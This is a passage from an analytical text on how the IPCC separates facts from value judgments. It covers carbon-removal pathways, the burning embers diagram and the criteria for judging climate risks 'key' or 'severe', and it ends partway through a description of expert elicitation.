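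Describing a pathway also involves choices. When the IPCC put the cost of stabilisation at up to 5.5% of world output in 2050, it added that this meant slowing annual growth by less than 0.12 percentage points. Both figures express the same loss. Politicians who oppose the policy will quote the 5.5%, while supporters will prefer the 0.12. Printing both, as the IPCC did, is probably the best an author can do, but the IPCC still had to choose which to put first.

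Edenhofer and Kowarsch anticipated much of this. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's warning that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other stakeholders in selecting pathways, including pathways that reflect opposing political positions, and stating the disputed assumptions. They also deny that value-free facts exist, so their approach does not require the map to be neutral.

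This answer is a better defence of "not prescriptive" than of "neutral". A government has more freedom with five routes chosen with the help of opponents than with one route chosen by economists. Participation also makes the selection fairer and easier to challenge, but it doesn't eliminate selection. The assessors must still select the stakeholders, and a farmer whose land might go to energy crops is harder to bring to a meeting than an official from an energy ministry.

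Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who avoid value judgments by falling back on statements of uncertainty can breach a "no-passing-the-buck" principle about when they ought to offer their own scientific judgment.

### Carbon removal as a test

Both sides can draw on an example from the Fifth Assessment Report. Many of its low-emission pathways relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. This method involves growing plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, burning them for energy, then capturing the carbon dioxide from the chimney and storing it underground. It was speculative at the scale the models assumed.

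Assuming future carbon removal can make "staying below the limit requires Y" a much milder demand without changing the limit. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the world can emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it passes some temperature limit, and that annual emissions hold steady at 40 billion tonnes. The allowance then lasts twelve and a half years. If modellers assume that people later in the century will remove 300 billion tonnes, total emissions can reach 800 billion tonnes, and the allowance lasts twenty years. If the removal never happens, people later in the century will live with the extra warming.

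Critics including Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modelling community of telling policymakers what they wanted to hear: that their targets were still achievable despite the lack of real emissions cuts. Mahony, more generously, calls the inclusion of these pathways a "laudable attempt" to keep the range of options open, in line with Edenhofer and Kowarsch's principles. But he also reports Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen's argument that the IPCC acted as a "corridor-maker" as well as a mapmaker, because it narrowed the routes to those that were feasible in economic models.

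There is some evidence for the narrowing. According to Anthropology News, the models most often represent policy by a carbon price and cannot represent individuals' decisions to live low-carbon lives. A pathway built on such decisions therefore has little chance of being included, whatever its merits. The published pathways can also influence later policy. Mahony notes that bioenergy with carbon capture has increasingly appeared in national policy scenarios since 2015, although it remains unproven. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, governments approved the outline of an IPCC methodology report on carbon removal, due in 2027, in late 2025. The pathways were not the only cause of these developments, since governments had their own reasons to like a technology that postpones hard choices.

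The case supports Havstad and Brown's complaint that the claim to neutrality misleads. No author wrote that the world should build these plants, but the pathways made one kind of future look more available than others. Yet Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend the obvious remedy, which is to compare those pathways with others that avoid large-scale removal and show how each would affect land and food. The IPCC had already started doing this in 2011, when a special report compared rival accounts of bioenergy's future. Modellers have since begun to explore scenarios that drop economic growth as the default aim. If the IPCC assesses those scenarios, some governments will surely call the assessment prescriptive.

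### Pressure on the norm in the Seventh Assessment

Much of the pressure to loosen the norm comes from frustration. Bremer and Wagner held their interviews between October 2024 and January 2025, during preparations for the Seventh Assessment Report. Interviewees tended to agree that the norm gives the IPCC legitimacy, but some found it constraining because they sometimes thought the findings clearly showed what had to be done, and the norm stopped them from saying so. In the early years it was possible to believe that evidence would persuade people to act, but after three decades of too little action, some feel an urge to prescribe.

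A sample of nine people, most of them senior and based in Europe, cannot show how common this feeling is. Gundersen also interviewed IPCC authors for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they still hold value-free science as a guiding ideal. It is also unclear whether prescriptions would help. Governments that ignore a conditional statement could ignore a recommendation just as easily, and the recommendation would give them a reason to dispute the findings behind it.

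The IPCC officially aims to become more practical without becoming prescriptive. About 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors met in London in September 2023 to discuss how to make the reports "actionable". The UK government's *IPCC AR7 idea generation workshop* defines an actionable report as one that helps someone understand how to take action, and a prescriptive report as one that tells them what they should do. "Action-oriented assessment" has since become one of three ambitions for the AR7 cycle, according to the IPCC's *Unpacking AR7 Ambitions* (2025). Actionable advice is again conditional, though the condition is unstated, because instructions on how to do something are only useful to a person who wants to do it.

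Others want the IPCC to give up its claim to neutrality but keep the ban on prescription. Noel Castree and colleagues, whom Mahony cites, call for openly political assessments that include many worldviews, among them those that question endless growth. By contrast, Pielke, in *To assess or to advocate*, accuses the IPCC of drifting towards overt advocacy and so risking confidence in its work. Burgess, in *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, argues that American climate science has lost public trust partly because people see its institutions as politicised, a charge in which he finds "grains of truth". He would let individual scientists speak their minds while their institutions stay out of contested moral questions.

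A change to the principles would have to go through the panel, which must review them at least every five years. The panel's member governments met in Hangzhou in early 2025, ran more than 30 hours over time, and still failed to agree on a timeline for the next reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

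## The five reasons for concern and the burning embers diagram

Governments had asked what science could contribute to deciding what is dangerous, but the IPCC was not allowed to prescribe an answer. *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern* (Smith, Schellnhuber et al., 2001), chapter 19 of Working Group II's contribution to the Third Assessment Report, condensed the group's roughly one thousand pages on climate impacts. It separated how negative the effects of climate change are from how unacceptable they are, and left the second question to readers as a value judgment. To help them make that judgment, the chapter sorted the harms into five "reasons for concern" and included a diagram of how each one worsens as the world warms.

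### From one measure to five categories

Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the diagram, tell its history in *Burning Embers* (2020). They report that the chapter's authors concluded, after some debate, that no single measure could capture the diversity of risks. The simplest summary would have been one number, such as the share of world income that a given amount of warming would destroy. But people were also concerned about how many would suffer and what would happen to ecosystems, and a total in dollars can hide both.

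The chapter projected that a "small" warming, up to about 2 °C above 1990, would have an effect on markets within a few per cent of world output, possibly a gain, but would harm most people in the world. Both can be true. If 30 people gain $1,000 each and 70 lose $400 each, the total rises by $2,000 although most of the group has lost.

Early drafts had only three categories: unique and threatened systems, global aggregate impacts, and large-scale singular events. The authors later added the distribution of impacts and extreme weather events. They took the categories from existing debates and literature, so the list reflects what people were already worried about and doesn't derive from any theory of harm. The definitions below follow the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, a guide to the Sixth Assessment Report's version:

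- *Unique and threatened systems* are distinctive ecosystems or human communities that climate change could damage or destroy. Coral reefs and tropical glaciers are examples, and so are small island states such as the atolls described earlier.
- *Extreme weather events* cover harm to health, livelihoods or ecosystems from heatwaves, floods, droughts and fires. Smith, Schneider and colleagues, who updated the five categories in *Assessing dangerous climate change* (2009), cite the European heatwave of 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people.
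- *Distribution of impacts* refers to how unevenly the harm falls on regions and populations. In 2001 the authors judged, with medium confidence, that a small warming would hurt markets in many developing countries and help them in many developed ones.
- *Global aggregate impacts* are effects that analysts can add up across the world in one measure, such as money, lives affected or species lost.
- *Large-scale singular events* are abrupt, drastic or irreversible changes in a physical system or an ecosystem, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Most of the type II thresholds in the 2004 concept paper belong here.

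The categories overlap. The Met Office also lists the loss of coral reefs among the singular events, and a single flood can count as extreme weather, widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and add to the global total. Summing the five would therefore count some harms more than once.

### How to read the diagram

Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues needed a single measure of climate change to compare the categories. Article 2 is about greenhouse gas concentrations, but most impact studies started from a change in temperature or rainfall. They considered five indicators, from emissions to the frequency of extreme events, and chose global mean temperature because they could relate it to the impact studies and, with some uncertainty, to concentrations.

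Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this choice left out regional changes in climate and the speed of warming. The same 2 °C of global warming could make a region much wetter or much drier, which would probably matter more to its farmers than the average temperature. They also had "no doubt" that 3 °C of warming within 50 years could be far worse than the same warming spread over 100 or 200. Leaving out speed is a serious gap in a diagram meant to inform Article 2, which calls for governments to act in time for ecosystems to adapt naturally, because that adaptation depends on the rate of change.

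In the chapter, the diagram is grey and lies on its side. The well-known version, from the 2001 Summary for Policymakers, has upright bars that run from white through yellow to red. Its creators nicknamed it "burning embers" after these colours. Each category has one bar, and the vertical axis shows the increase in global mean temperature. At 2.5 °C above 1990, the bars for unique systems and extreme weather are red, those for distribution and aggregate impacts are partway from yellow to red, and the bar for singular events has not begun to turn red.

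A panel on the left shows how much warming the IPCC projected by 2100 under different emissions scenarios, so a reader can find the temperature for a scenario and then check each bar's colour at that temperature. Height on a bar represents temperature, not the amount of harm, so the most worrying bar is the one whose red starts lowest.

The change from yellow to red marks where the authors judged that risks become substantial. Smith, Schneider and colleagues summarised the 2001 figures in degrees above 1990. The last column adds the 0.6 °C of earlier warming, to make them roughly comparable with current reports:

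| Category | Yellow to red, above 1990 | Above the late 19th century |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1–2 °C | 1.6–2.6 °C |
| Extreme weather events | 1–2 °C | 1.6–2.6 °C |
| Distribution of impacts | 2–3 °C | 2.6–3.6 °C |
| Global aggregate impacts | 2–3 °C | 2.6–3.6 °C |
| Large-scale singular events | above 4–5 °C | above 4.6–5.6 °C |

Later reports have moved most of these transitions to lower temperatures. Even on the 2001 figures, the first two bars start to turn red at about 1 °C above 1990, which was the temperature in September 2026.

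The colours fade into one another because the exact temperature at which each change belongs was uncertain. The 2001 chapter described the temperatures as "approximate indications of impacts, not as absolute thresholds". In their 2009 update, Smith and colleagues named a second source of uncertainty, the subjective judgment involved in combining risks across many sectors and regions into one bar.

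They also suggested that a reader could take a narrow transition to mean that the risk rises quickly with temperature. A wide transition could then mean either that harm increases gradually, like the damage from a rising sea, or that it arrives suddenly at a temperature nobody can identify precisely, like the collapse of an ice sheet. The difference matters to policymakers because stopping slightly too late does only slightly more damage if harm is gradual, but might mean losing the whole ice sheet if there is a hidden threshold. Since the Fifth Assessment Report, authors have attached a confidence level to each transition, but this doesn't fully separate the two cases either.

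### What the colours mean

The burning embers diagram had a predecessor that, unlike the embers, was part of an argument for a target. In 1990 and 1991, researchers connected with the advisory group that proposed an early 2 °C limit published a "traffic light" diagram of climate risk, which changed from green to amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2 °C. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) quotes two of these researchers telling governments to "go for the green light" and to avoid the red one entirely.

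Mahony and Hulme interviewed 11 scientists who worked on the embers between 1999 and 2009. They found that the chapter team had first considered a similar scale from green to red. The team replaced the green with white because green would have suggested that some amount of warming carried no risk, or was even safe, which they did not believe.

The IPCC's own doctrine provides a good argument for this. "Safe" is a value judgment just as "dangerous" is, since it means that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the argument applies equally to red, which the authors kept even though it would worry some readers, while rejecting the colour that would have reassured others.

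The IPCC defined the three colours loosely in the 2001 summary. For the Fifth Assessment Report, the authors tightened the definitions and added purple. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the IPCC "burning embers"*, treat the resulting four levels as the scale in use ever since. With the wording from Zommers and colleagues' history, slightly condensed, the two schemes compare as follows:

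| Colour | 2001 | Since the Fifth Assessment Report |
|---|---|---|
| White | Neutral, or small negative or positive impacts or risks | Undetectable: no impacts that researchers can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Yellow | Negative impacts for some systems, or low risks | Moderate: impacts that researchers can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| Red | More widespread or larger negative impacts or risks | High: severe and widespread impacts, rated high on one or more criteria for key risks |
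| Purple | Not used | Very high: rated very high on all the criteria, including irreversible harm and limits to adaptation |

To "attribute" an impact means showing that climate change contributed to it. More frequent flooding downstream of a new housing estate, for example, might instead be due to rain running off the concrete. The new test makes the boundary between white and yellow more factual, because people who disagree about how much a glacier matters can still agree that it is shrinking and why.

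This also changes what white means. In 2001 it meant little or no harm, but now it means that nobody has demonstrated harm, which may simply reflect a lack of measurements. Zommers and colleagues think the attribution requirement probably contributed to the Fifth Assessment Report's lower rating of the risk from extreme weather at small amounts of warming, so the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that the weather had become less threatening.

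The labels changed too. Yellow included "low risks" in 2001 and now means "moderate", so the current scale has no level called low. A risk goes straight from undetectable to moderate once researchers can detect and attribute its effects. The Met Office, explaining the scale to the public, describes the first level as low ("undetectable"). Most readers would probably read it that way too, although a risk that nobody can yet detect isn't necessarily low.

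The diagram covers only the risk that human interference adds, so bad weather can still occur where a bar is white. Mahony and Hulme point out that the bar for extreme weather is white at temperatures below those of 1990, although there were plenty of storms and droughts before then. Counting only added risk suits Article 2, but someone whose house has flooded may not care whether human interference contributed.

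### No ranking and no line

Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues declined to say which category matters most or to mark a temperature as dangerous, although doing both would have made the diagram more useful to a minister with little time.

They wrote that they made no judgment about whether any reason for concern is more important than the others, and that they did not try to combine the five into a single "bottom line". They explain in the executive summary that a credible combination does not appear to be possible. In the conclusions they add "or perhaps even appropriate", which is a different reason. Better methods might one day make a combination possible, but if combining the categories is inappropriate, experts should not do it even then, because the weights express how much people care about ice sheets compared with, say, income. The 2009 paper similarly calls an objective ranking "impossible".

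The order of the bars has little to do with importance, though a reader could still mistake it for a ranking, especially since the IPCC now numbers them from one to five. The chapter lists extreme weather fourth, while the diagram puts it second. According to Mahony and Hulme, the diagram's creators chose the order mainly because it looked best, with the yellow starting progressively higher from the second bar to the fifth.

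The diagram keeps the five reasons for concern in separate bars, but each bar still combines very different things. The first covers coral reefs, tropical glaciers and indigenous communities, and somebody had to decide how much damage to which of them was enough to turn it red. Smith, Schneider and colleagues acknowledged that no single measure could describe even one category, and that they had therefore combined several by expert judgment. Five bars make the weighing easier to see than one number would, but much of it still happens within each bar, where readers can't see it.

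The authors were almost as consistent in refusing to say what is dangerous. Early in the chapter, they say they "cannot answer" that question. Yet in the conclusions they ask what change in temperature is "dangerous" and offer preliminary conclusions about what "may be dangerous for each reason for concern". The matching sentence in the executive summary is more consistent with the refusal, referring instead to the "potential severity and risk of impacts". The slip in the conclusions is understandable, since the authors had just sorted the evidence by temperature to help people judge danger.

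The findings also leave out the cost of limiting warming, so a government could agree with every risk level shown in the diagram and still prefer some high risk to the measures needed to avoid it.

Smith and colleagues updated the diagram in a 2009 paper whose title begins "Assessing dangerous climate change". They stated explicitly in the caption that the colours show how risk rises and do not mark dangerous interference, which they called a value judgment.

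### Whether red can mean anything but danger

Mahony and Hulme doubt that colours can be as neutral as the caption requires. Scientists have used red for high temperatures since the nineteenth century, which is a neutral reason to use it in the diagram. But red has stood for danger in Western cultures for much longer, and Mahony and Hulme argue that the diagram gets much of its power from that association.

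In 2004 Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider, both insiders, interpreted the diagram in a way that may be the most telling misreading of it. They marked the temperature at which each bar begins to turn red, treated the five marks as a probability distribution for the threshold of dangerous interference, and described the red zones as "a consensus estimate" of it. If each bar counts for a fifth, the rounded figures in the table above give a 40% probability that warming of 1.5 °C above 1990 is dangerous, because two bars have begun to turn red by then. At 3 °C four bars have, and the probability is 80%. Using thresholds obtained in this way, Mastrandrea and Schneider calculated that climate policy could reduce the probability of dangerous interference from about 45% to nearly zero.

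The method requires weights, which the 2001 report deliberately left out. Someone who cared most about coral reefs and atolls could call the warming dangerous from about 1 °C, while someone who worried only about ice sheets and ocean currents might not do so until 4 °C. Counting all five bars equally may be a reasonable compromise, but it is still a value judgment, and presenting the result as a percentage hides it. Mastrandrea and Schneider both co-wrote the 2009 paper that warned against reading the colours as danger.

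A report on a scientific conference held before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit included the embers and added a line that the original lacked, a "2 °C guardrail". Because the diagram's axis measured warming from 1990, the guardrail appeared at about 1.4 °C. Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, found that people had used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold at which climate change becomes dangerous, so the colours evidently don't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Some governments nevertheless thought the colours came too close to judging what is dangerous, and this contributed to the diagram being left out of the 2007 summary.

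Marbaix and colleagues collected all the embers that the IPCC had published up to the Sixth Assessment Report, most of them for specific systems and regions. Excluding cases with high adaptation, they found that half of the assessed risks pass from moderate to high between 1.5 °C and about 2 to 2.3 °C of warming. This range agrees with the IPCC's separate assessment of the five reasons for concern, but they don't call it dangerous. Their count gives every ember equal weight, whether it covers a single ecosystem or a continent's food supply. The result also depends on which risks IPCC authors happened to assess, and Marbaix and colleagues note that the regional embers cover only about half the world.

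Experiments on how readers understand the embers would help, but the closest evidence comes from research on volcanic hazard maps. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tracked the eye movements of 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand while they made decisions about a hypothetical eruption. Maps that combined the hazards into zones from low to high could lead people to perceive a greater threat than maps that outlined each hazard separately. People also looked at the combined maps less and made more cautious decisions under pressure. The embers combine hazards in a similar way, so they may have a similar effect. However, a family deciding whether to leave home is in a very different position from a delegate studying a chart of the next century, and the study compared types of map, not red with another colour.

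Researchers could easily test whether the colour affects judgments of danger by showing one group of officials the coloured diagram and another the grey one from the 2001 chapter, then asking both at what temperature climate change becomes dangerous. If the answers differed, the colour would be responsible, since both versions contain the same assessment of risk. If they didn't, the explanation would more likely be that any scale from little to severe harm leads people to look for the point where harm becomes unacceptable, whatever the colour.

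## How a risk qualifies as "key" or "severe"

Whether a bar on the current burning embers diagram turns red or purple depends on how the risk rates against the IPCC's criteria for key risks. A key risk is one that could become severe and is therefore relevant to interpreting Article 2. Working Group II used different criteria in its 2007, 2014 and 2022 reports. They differ most on whether scientists should judge the importance of what is at risk, which is close to judging whether losing it would be dangerous.

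### The seventh criterion

In the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC wrote about "key vulnerabilities" rather than key risks. The term was loose. As the IPCC explained, it could refer to a low-lying island, to the flooding of the island, or to the disintegrating ice sheet behind the flood. To pick out the key ones, the IPCC took seven criteria from the literature. A harmful impact is more likely to be key if:

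- its *magnitude* is large, either because it affects a large area or many people or because the damage is intense;
- its *timing* is early, or it arrives suddenly;
- it is *persistent or irreversible*, like the extinction of a species;
- its *likelihood* is high (the authors' confidence in the estimate belongs to the same criterion);
- there is little *potential for adaptation*;
- its *distribution* across regions or groups of people is very uneven;
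- the system at risk has great *importance*.

The authors regarded magnitude, timing and persistence as largely factual. They saw normative elements in judgments about importance, the fairness of a distribution and how well adaptation will work, and also in the choice of which factual criteria to use.

Even the factual criteria leave room for dispute. Melting ice shelves in the next 100 to 200 years might commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to an irreversible loss that takes far longer. The IPCC's 2007 assessment allowed such a delayed harm to count as key, but noted that a decision-maker's view of it could depend on the discount rate. It also reported both optimistic and pessimistic views of adaptation from the literature.

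They called importance a "salient, though subjective" criterion. One of their examples compares two mountain snowpacks of equal size, one with a large population downstream that depends on the meltwater and one with few people below it. The first may seem more important, but magnitude already includes the number of people affected, so this example hardly needs a separate criterion. Their other example, which is harder to reduce to a count, is an ecosystem that may seem important because it is the only home of many species or because it contains an endangered animal that people happen to love.

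According to a footnote by Smith and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2007 chapter, the IPCC authors applied only six of the seven criteria. They left out importance because it is "really a subjective judgment by a potential decision-maker" and so comes too close to prescribing policy. In the chapter itself, however, the IPCC states that it identified key vulnerabilities "based on seven criteria". The footnote is probably more accurate, and the IPCC's technical summary of the same report puts "importance" in quotation marks, which suggests some unease. But someone who read only the chapter could not have known that one criterion wasn't used.

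The footnote also uses "prescriptive" too broadly, since calling a coral reef important does not tell a government to do anything. The authors may have wanted to avoid value judgments, but they had already admitted to making some when they applied the other six criteria.

### Importance returns and is set aside again

Seven years later the criterion was back in use. *Understanding and responding to danger from climate change* (Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2016) lists "importance of the affected systems" among the criteria applied to identify key risks in the Fifth Assessment Report. The IPCC's first draft of the relevant chapter also included the importance of the exposed system, and the IPCC confirmed in the Sixth Assessment Report that importance had been an explicit criterion in the Fifth.

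Mach and colleagues list it without explaining why it had returned. One likely reason is that the Fifth Assessment Report's new definition of risk referred to consequences "where something of value is at stake". With value already in the definition, a ban on judging importance would have been hard to defend. The work had also spread to the regional and sectoral chapters, whose authors had to choose which of many local risks deserved attention, which is difficult without some view of what matters locally.

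The same authors gave more prominence to vulnerability. Birkmann's slides for climate negotiators, in *Human interferences with the climate system*, explain that a risk can be key because either the hazard or the vulnerability is high. A moderate flood could therefore qualify if it threatened people with no means of coping.

For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* took the opposite approach. It described importance as an overarching factor but declined to make its own "judgements about the importance of particular risks", because values differ between people and change over time. Some people care a great deal about preserving a historic building and others do not, and a commuter railway matters to the households that use it. The paper applied four other criteria: magnitude, likelihood, timing and the ability to respond.

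| Criterion | 2007 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Likelihood | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Timing | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Irreversibility | Applied, with persistence | Applied, with timing | Part of magnitude |
| Ability to adapt or respond | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Distribution | Applied | Not listed | Not listed |
| Persistent vulnerability or exposure | Not listed | Applied | Part of timing |
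| Importance | Listed, not applied | Applied | Acknowledged, not judged |

The 2022 report only partly avoids the problem. It defines importance as the degree of relevance to interpreting dangerous interference, and a key risk as one that is "especially relevant" to that interpretation. By these definitions, an author who calls a risk key has judged it important. But the report does avoid ranking the things at risk by how much people care about them.

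They also limited the assessment to dangerous interference during this century. If an ice sheet began an unstoppable collapse in 2080, the assessment of key risks would include the flooding it caused by 2100 but not the metres of sea-level rise in later centuries. The diagram's bar for large-scale singular events still covers ice sheets. The limit keeps the work manageable, but like any time horizon it is partly a value judgment.

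### From nominations to eight groups

Authors nominate key risks in the chapters on particular regions and sectors by applying the criteria to the literature. Mach and colleagues count 142 key risks in the Fifth Assessment Report, many of them for individual cities. Of these, 26 regional risks reached the Summary for Policymakers. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the published chapter gives the number as more than 120, and the IPCC's technical summary gives it as 127.

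The nominating authors relied on studies that projected hazard, exposure and vulnerability together where these existed. Where there were none, they inferred a potentially severe risk from current vulnerability and the expectation that hazards would grow. This keeps poorly studied regions on the list, but it does not account for how those regions may develop.

According to Mach and colleagues, "high confidence" in a key risk in the Fifth Assessment Report meant that the risk met several criteria and that robust evidence supported this. It didn't necessarily mean that the harm was probable.

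In both reports, a synthesis team sorted the risks into eight groups, because a list of more than a hundred is too long to be much use to a minister. The Sixth Assessment Report calls these groups *representative key risks*. Half of the synthesis chapter's authors first independently assigned the nominated risks to candidate groups. All the chapter's authors then discussed the results and proposed a list, which they took to about 20 authors from other chapters before settling on the final eight. Peace and human mobility were new. The groups overlap, since a drought can threaten water, food and health at once.

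A team of four to nine people then assessed each group and decided under what conditions it would become severe. In the Fifth report, authors instead rated each risk at set dates and temperatures, once with current adaptation and once with high adaptation. Mach and colleagues converted the ratings for 97 of the risks to a scale from 0 to 5. The average for the end of the century was 3.4 both at 2 °C of warming with current adaptation and at 4 °C with high adaptation. Mach and colleagues warn that levels aren't necessarily comparable between regions and sectors, which makes any average hard to interpret, so the match doesn't establish that adaptation can make up for two degrees of warming.

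In the Sixth, the teams worked the other way round. They started from a definition of severe harm and asked which combinations of three conditions would produce it:

- *Warming* is high if it matches a scenario of very high emissions, which gives 3.0–6.2 °C by the end of the century. It is low if it matches a scenario of strong emission cuts, which gives 0.9–2.3 °C, and medium in between.
- *Exposure and vulnerability* are high, medium or low compared with the range of futures in the literature, from more equal and prosperous societies to poorer and more divided ones.
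- *Adaptation* is high if societies do nearly everything they could, and low if they continue today's trends.

The IPCC's summary diagram shows each combination as three coloured circles. Dots show confidence, and stars show whether the risk is severe almost everywhere or only for particular places or groups.

### Heat deaths, from nomination to severity

Heat deaths are the easiest case to follow through the whole procedure. The health chapter team and several regional chapter teams nominated health risks, and the synthesis team grouped heat with diseases carried by insects or water under "human health".

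The health team chose to count a sustained rise of more than about 2 to 4 deaths per 10,000 people per year as severe. To justify the range, it pointed to two causes of death with substantial global effects. Traffic accidents kill about 1.6 people per 10,000 each year, and COVID-19 was killing about 4 per 10,000 as of April 2021. In a world of eight billion people, the range corresponds to 1.6 to 3.2 million additional deaths a year.

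It then looked for projections that reached this level. One study projected that, with high warming and a highly vulnerable society, heat would cause up to 7 additional deaths per 10,000 people by 2100, even after allowing for adaptation. With medium warming and the same vulnerability, it projected only about 1. The team concluded, with medium confidence, that heat deaths would become severe at global and regional scales if both warming and vulnerability are high.

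Every step is visible, so a reader can redo the last one with a different threshold. Medium warming is roughly enough to reach a threshold of 1 death per 10,000, but heat would pose no severe global risk even at high warming if the threshold were 10 per 10,000. The choice of threshold matters as much here as the difference between two emissions scenarios. Comparing heat with traffic and a pandemic helps a reader picture the harm, but people tolerate traffic deaths partly because they want to drive, and it's not obvious that they should accept the same number from heat.

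The teams found that most risks across the eight groups become severe on a broad scale only with high warming, high exposure or vulnerability, or low adaptation, and often with several of these together. But risks to ecosystems and water security can become severe at medium or even low warming, and some Arctic coastal communities and communities that depend on coral reefs would face severe risks even with high adaptation.

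This complicates the use of key risks under Article 2, whose objective is defined as a level of greenhouse gases. The same level may pose severe risks to a poor and divided society but tolerable risks to a prosperous one. Policies that keep the level low can also do harm. In one projection, climate change adds 24 million undernourished people by 2050 in a scenario with little mitigation. The increase is about 78 million in a low-warming scenario, because the projection also includes the side effects of mitigation policies. The IPCC's definition allows for such side effects, but the chapter does not assess the risks of mitigation separately, and none of the three circles represents them.

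### Eight teams and their yardsticks

The teams worked from common guidelines, but each wrote its own definition of "severe". The IPCC acknowledges that these definitions are based on the teams' judgment and that the conclusions depend on those definitions.

| Group | Examples of what the team counted as severe |
|---|---|
| Low-lying coasts | Irreversible loss of land, livelihoods or culture, with no global number |
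| Ecosystems | Loss of a tenth or more of species, or death of over half of a population |
| Critical infrastructure | Damage and maintenance costs several times current levels |
| Living standards | Yearly economic losses that match the worst recessions in history |
| Human health | More than about 2–4 extra deaths per 10,000 people per year |
| Food security | Tens to hundreds of millions more people affected, measured by undernourishment |
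| Water security | A further billion people in chronic water scarcity |
| Peace and mobility | At least 1,000 extra battle deaths in one country in a year |

The teams' thresholds for "severe" represent different amounts of harm. In a country of 50 million people, 1,000 battle deaths amount to 0.2 per 10,000, a tenth of the lower end of the health team's range. Heat would have to kill about 10,000 people there each year to reach that lower end. The peace team chose a lower number because it matches the conventional definition of war, and because wars also destroy homes, drive people out and disrupt food supplies. Still, a reader who compares rows of the table will be comparing the teams' standards as well as the risks.

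The likelihood criterion is applied just as unevenly. The peace team drew on an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgments, which put the probability of severe and widespread effects on armed conflict at 26% if the world warms by 4 °C and societies stay as they are. In the IPCC's vocabulary, that outcome is "unlikely". The team nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that such warming would produce severe risks to peace. That is reasonable, since a one-in-four chance of such effects is alarming, but the criteria don't specify how low the probability would have to be for the risk not to count as severe.

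The teams also had to decide whose harm to count. Diarrhoea kills up to 53 of every 10,000 infants in Africa each year, so a rise of only 5% adds more than 2 deaths per 10,000 and crosses the health team's threshold. The team called this a severe risk for those infants. If infants make up 3% of a population, however, the same deaths add less than 0.1 per 10,000 to the rate for everyone, which is below the threshold. The health team chose to apply its global threshold to vulnerable groups separately, although the four criteria did not require this. Its choice restores some of the concern with distribution, which was a separate criterion in 2007.

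### Two water risks that change places

The criteria often conflict. Mach and colleagues give the example of weighing the near-certain destruction of coral reefs in a small area against a near-certain but slight fall in crop yields over a very large one. In the Fifth Assessment Report, each author team made such trade-offs itself. The Sixth Assessment Report offers little more guidance. It describes the relative influence of the criteria as "case-specific and left to author judgement", though in general a risk is higher the more criteria it meets.

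Two risks from the water group show how much this can matter. One is chronic water scarcity, defined as less than 1,000 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person per year. About 1.6 billion people live with it now, and 2 °C of warming could add between 800 million and 3 billion. The other is the loss of ways of life that depend on water, snow or ice. For Inuit communities, travel on sea ice is central to freedom and mental well-being, and losing the ice can amount to being dispossessed of their environment.

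Scarcity is far larger by the number of people affected. But dams and water transfers can relieve some of it, at great expense and after years or decades of construction, whereas a community can't rebuild a way of life around ice that no longer exists. Suppose, using invented scores out of 5, that scarcity gets 5 for the number of people and 2 for irreversibility, and the loss of Inuit culture gets 1 and 5. If the number of people counts for a share *w* of the total and irreversibility for the rest, the scores are:

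Scarcity: 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 3*w*

Culture: *w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 4*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 43%. Anyone who gives the number of people more weight than that ranks scarcity above the loss of culture, and a lower weight reverses the order.

The IPCC does not use scores like these, but the way it arranges its criteria can affect how much each one counts. In 2007 persistence and reversibility together formed one of seven criteria. In 2022 irreversibility was one of five aspects of magnitude, which was itself one of four criteria. An author who weighted everything equally at each level would have given persistence and reversibility together a seventh of the total weight in 2007, and irreversibility a twentieth in 2022. Authors don't have to weight things equally, and some may give irreversibility much more weight, but readers would have trouble telling what weights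 they used.

The water team avoided choosing between the two risks. It defined severe scarcity globally, by the additional billion people affected, and severe cultural loss locally, by whether a community permanently loses a key part of its way of life. Both risks can then qualify as severe, however small the community. This is fairer to the Inuit than a single global count would be, but it doesn't rank the risks. A government that could fund either a reservoir or support for an Arctic community, but not both, would still have to decide which loss is worse.

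## How experts decide where the colours change

The criteria for key risks help authors judge whether a harm is severe, but to draw the burning embers diagram they also need to decide at what temperatures the level of risk changes. A small group of people who have read the literature judges each risk transition, the range of warming over which a risk passes from one level to the next. For most of the diagram's history, these groups talked until they agreed, and outsiders had little way of knowing how they reached their decisions.

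### From discussion to protocol

In 2001 the chapter's authors set the transitions at their regular meetings and revised them after each round of review. Zommers and colleagues write that the process was "not conducted nor documented systematically". The 2007 assessment used much the same process, though only two of its chapter's nineteen authors had worked on the 2001 chapter. In 2014 the authors checked their first judgments against the key risks that other chapters had nominated, but they still set the transitions by group consensus.

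The IPCC's 2019 special report on climate change and land introduced a formal protocol. Eight of its authors, from different chapters, regions and disciplines, took part in the expert elicitation:

1. They reviewed more than 300 articles and entered the evidence in a shared database.
2. They agreed on thresholds for each level of risk. A risk was moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm under 1 million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land (from about the area of Spain to a little less than that of India).
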